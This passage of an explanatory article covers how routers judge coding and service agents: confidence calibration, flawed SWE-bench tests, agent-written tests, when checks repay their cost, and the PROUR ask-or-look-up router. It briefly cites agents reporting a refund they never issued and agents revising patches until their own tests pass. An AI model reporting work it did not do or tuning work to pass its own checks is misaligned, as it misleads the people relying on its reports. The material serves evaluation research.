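Xuan and colleagues also tried training the agents to state their confidence more accurately. One reward gave a point for a right answer and subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence. A right answer with zero confidence earned 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence. With this reward, the small search agent's ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy fell from 43 to 22 percent. Under a second reward, right answers always scored higher than wrong ones. Accuracy rose slightly, to 46 percent, but ECE was still 0.30.

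### Tests that pass faulty patches

Tests are often wrong too, which is the most serious objection to trusting them over scores. Researchers have measured these errors in detail for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with tests.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for faulty patches that had passed the existing tests. A language model wrote extra tests for code that those tests didn't reach. It then wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed the existing tests, and wrote more tests to catch them. The team ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents and rejected 2,184, or 20 percent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

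In one task, the code had to hand a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so it passed 25 patches that would fail if the password were a number. A pass is evidence only of what the test checked, which here was that text passwords work.

The new tests also had faults. Yu and colleagues found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the reference solution, and they corrected those tests before calculating these results.

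Simpler checks find fewer faulty patches. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that 7.8 percent of passing patches from three tools failed when the researchers ran all the developers' tests, not just those in the files the original fix had changed.

Sometimes a test is sound but the program that records its result is faulty. *UTBoost* (2025) identifies errors in how SWE-bench's evaluation program read the test logs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that correcting the log reader alone changed the recorded outcome for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified. It also describes an older experiment on repairing the PHP programming language, in which the patched version of PHP helped evaluate its own test results.

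### Tests that fail correct patches

Aggarwal and Hu used two judging models to find overly strict tests, and the models flagged 23 percent of SWE-bench Verified. One flagged task is to stop a date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", which isn't in the bug report. A patch that returned the date as entered would stop the crash but fail the test.

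When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the flagged tests, 61 percent of the failed patches passed. Some of those patches may still have been wrong, since loosening any test lets more patches through. To measure that effect, they also forced a model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. This let 29 percent of the failed patches pass, and most of those they inspected had a real fault that the loosened test no longer caught. They therefore treat 61 percent as an upper limit on the share of failed patches that were correct.

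Their counts and those of Yu and colleagues give a rough idea of how reliable the official test results were for leading agents. About 80 percent of the passing patches also passed the stronger tests. Of the roughly 3,250 failing patches on tasks where the two judges agreed, at most 1,331, or 41 percent, were correct. A failure was still a strong warning, but a router that treated it as proof that a patch was wrong could have discarded many good patches.

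As agents improve, false alarms make up a larger share of test failures. With the test in the opening example, a failure lowers a confidence of 0.50 to 0.07 but a confidence of 0.90 only to 0.39, because fewer of the patches at 0.90 are wrong. The same effect probably contributes to an OpenAI finding that Aggarwal and Hu cite. Of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve, at least 59 percent had tests that reject correct solutions.

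### Tests that agents write themselves

A deployed coding agent rarely has official tests for a new task, so it often writes its own. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests for 619 tasks and ran them on 82,579 patches that the official tests had already labelled correct or incorrect. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 89 percent of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50 percent of the correct ones.

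The next table shows how tests of different quality should change a calibrated confidence of 0.90. The rows for named models use the rates Lu and colleagues measured. The table counts runs with no clear verdict as mistakes by the test, so the models' tests may be somewhat better than they look here.

| Test | Fails on correct patches | Fails on wrong patches | Confidence after a failure | Confidence after a pass |
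|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test in the opening example | 5% | 70% | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| A test that misses more faults | 5% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| A test that is too strict | 30% | 70% | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Tests by Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% | 74% | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Tests by Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 86% | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Tests by GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 89% | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| A test that ignores the patch | 30% | 30% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

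The more reliable the evidence, therefore, the more it should override the score. If a patch with a confidence of 0.90 fails the test in the opening example, it is more likely wrong than right. Failing a test written by GPT-5.6 Sol lowers the same confidence only to 0.83. That model's tests catch more faults than any others in the table, but they raise so many false alarms that a failure is only weak evidence that the patch is wrong.

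In one task, a web server crashed if its settings listed several default addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test checked that the crash was gone, but it also required an error message when the list was empty. Neither the bug report nor the official tests included that requirement. The test rejected about half of the correct patches.

The measured rates may not apply to ordinary work, because Lu and colleagues removed tasks whose bugs were easy to reproduce. The study's labels also come from official tests, although the researchers first dropped tasks whose official tests looked weak or too strict. The rates are averages over very different tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected every incorrect patch on 48 percent of tasks and accepted every correct patch on 29 percent. Running the same test again wouldn't help, since a test that checks for an unnecessary error message will reject a correct patch without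 that message every time.

Tests that an agent writes can also reflect the same misunderstanding as its patch. In an experiment on 449 tasks described by Wu and colleagues, 50 of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed generated tests failed the hidden official ones, as did 58 of 176 from GPT-4o. After the models used the generated tests to revise their patches, more patches passed those tests, but the share of passing patches that failed the official tests rose from 22 to 25 percent for Claude and from 33 to 36 percent for GPT-4o. Once an agent has revised its work until a test passes, that pass is weaker evidence than a pass on a test the agent never saw.

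### When a check is worth its cost

A router should run quick, nearly conclusive checks on every task, regardless of the model's confidence score. For example, looking up whether a refund exists takes almost no time and catches the runs in which an agent reports a refund it never issued.

Slower checks, such as a full test suite or an hour of an engineer's time, have to justify their price. A check is worth paying for only if its result could change what the router does. Take the earlier prices, with $1 for a success and an extra $0.10 to escalate to a large model that succeeds 93 percent of the time, so that escalating is worth $0.83. Accepting a patch with a confidence of 0.90 is worth $0.90. If the router first runs the test from the opening example, accepts the patches that pass and escalates the rest, the average value is

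0.855 + 0.115 × 0.83 = $0.95

The test is therefore worth up to $0.05 per patch. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Best choice without the test | Value without the test | Value with the test | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Escalate | $0.83 | $0.83 | $0.00 |
| 0.70 | Escalate | $0.83 | $0.87 | $0.04 |
| 0.83 | Either | $0.83 | $0.92 | $0.09 |
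| 0.90 | Accept | $0.90 | $0.95 | $0.05 |
| 0.95 | Accept | $0.95 | $0.97 | $0.02 |
| 0.99 | Accept | $0.99 | $0.99 | $0.00 |

The test is most useful near the escalation threshold, where the routing decision is least certain. At a confidence of 0.60, even a pass leaves the confidence just below the threshold, so the router would escalate either way. A calibrated score is useful here because the calculation requires an actual probability.

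The test's value also depends on having a better option for the patches that fail it. If the large model succeeds on only half of those patches, escalating one is worth $0.40 and accepting it is worth $0.39. At a confidence of 0.90, the test is then worth about a tenth of a cent, unless a person can take over.

*Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (Liang and Kawaguchi, 2026) uses similar reasoning in a controller that can request more model answers instead of checks on the environment. On mathematics problems, the controller can return the answer that a verifying model prefers, return the most common answer, or request more answers and decide again. It estimates each option's chance of success, subtracts a penalty for computation to get the option's value, and picks the highest. It used 30 percent less computation than the best fixed number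 of answers and scored slightly better after the penalty. Calibrating the estimates in a simpler version improved the result and reduced computation. Liang and Kawaguchi also prove that errors in the estimates can't change the choice if each error is less than half the difference in value between the best two options.

In the last row of the table, a failed test lowers a calibrated score of 0.99 only to 0.88, so the router should still accept the patch. This is only because the test raises a false alarm on one correct patch in twenty, while just one in a hundred patches with that score is wrong. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1 percent, a failure would lower the score from 0.99 to 0.12. For a patch scored 0.99 and a test that catches 70 percent of faults, a failure makes an error more likely than not once the false-alarm rate is below about 0.7 percent.

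When a reliable test fails, a router should never accept the result, however confident the agent is. If the operator suspects a false alarm, someone should examine the test and, if it is wrong, fix it for every later patch. Overriding the test because the agent is confident would be especially risky in coding, where agents were often confident about patches that failed.

The shop can turn this into a fixed order for each request:

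1. Run every cheap check whose failure would be close to conclusive.
2. If one fails, don't accept the result. Let the agent try again, or send the request to a larger model or a person, depending on what failed.
3. If they all pass, update the confidence, and run a slower check only if its result could change the route and is worth its price.
4. Where no useful check exists, compare the calibrated confidence with the escalation threshold.

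### A router that can ask the customer or look things up

Before an agent acts, missing information can be as much of a problem as a wrong answer. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built PROUR, a router that chooses at each step whether to act, ask the user a question or check the environment. They classified 19,022 events in simulated airline and retail service: 89 percent concerned information the agent could get from policies, records or other tools, and 11 percent concerned something only the customer knew.

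Suppose a customer asks to move to a later flight. An agent that only asks questions may ask for a ticket number it could have looked up, while one that only checks records may find the available flights but book the wrong one because it never asked what the customer meant by "later".

PROUR separates these cases by having a model propose five interpretations of what the customer wants and estimate the agent's likely next actions under each. It then calculates two quantities from the entropy of those actions:

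uncertainty about the world = average entropy within each interpretation

uncertainty about the user = entropy of all the actions pooled − average entropy within each interpretation

Suppose there are only two interpretations, and "later that day" definitely leads to one booking while "on a later date" definitely leads to another. The entropy is zero within each interpretation and 0.69 when they are pooled, so all the uncertainty is about what the user meant. If both interpretations leave the agent split evenly between changing the ticket and refusing because the fare may not allow it, the entropy is 0.69 both within each interpretation and overall. All the uncertainty is then about the world, and the agent should look up the fare rules.

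If uncertainty about the user is above 0.25, the router asks the customer a question. Otherwise, if uncertainty about the world is above 0.20, it checks the environment. Otherwise, it acts. It asks before checking because the right thing to look up may depend on the customer's answer. The checks use only read-only tools, so a check can't issue a refund by accident.

With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the router raised average success on the airline and retail tasks from 17.4 to 28.2 percent and cut the average number of steps from 28.9 to 21.3. Success was 25.2 percent when only questions were allowed and 22.9 percent when only checks were. With a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the router raised success from 37.1 to 48.2 percent.

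The entropy calculation's contribution to this is less clear. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a prompt telling a model to choose among the three options, the success rate was 25.8 percent. That is 2.4 points lower, or about four of the 115 retail tasks and one of the 50 airline tasks. The quality of the questions mattered more. With the same routing rule, training the small model that wrote the questions and search requests raised the success rate from 22.5 to 28.2 percent.

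PROUR also checks the environment only when the agent's likely actions disagree. An agent that consistently proposes the same wrong action has low entropy, so it would act without looking anything up. In the lamp example, an agent that always proposes an $80 refund would never check what the customer paid. The shop should look up the order on every refund request and use a rule like PROUR's to decide when to ask the customer a question or run a slower check.
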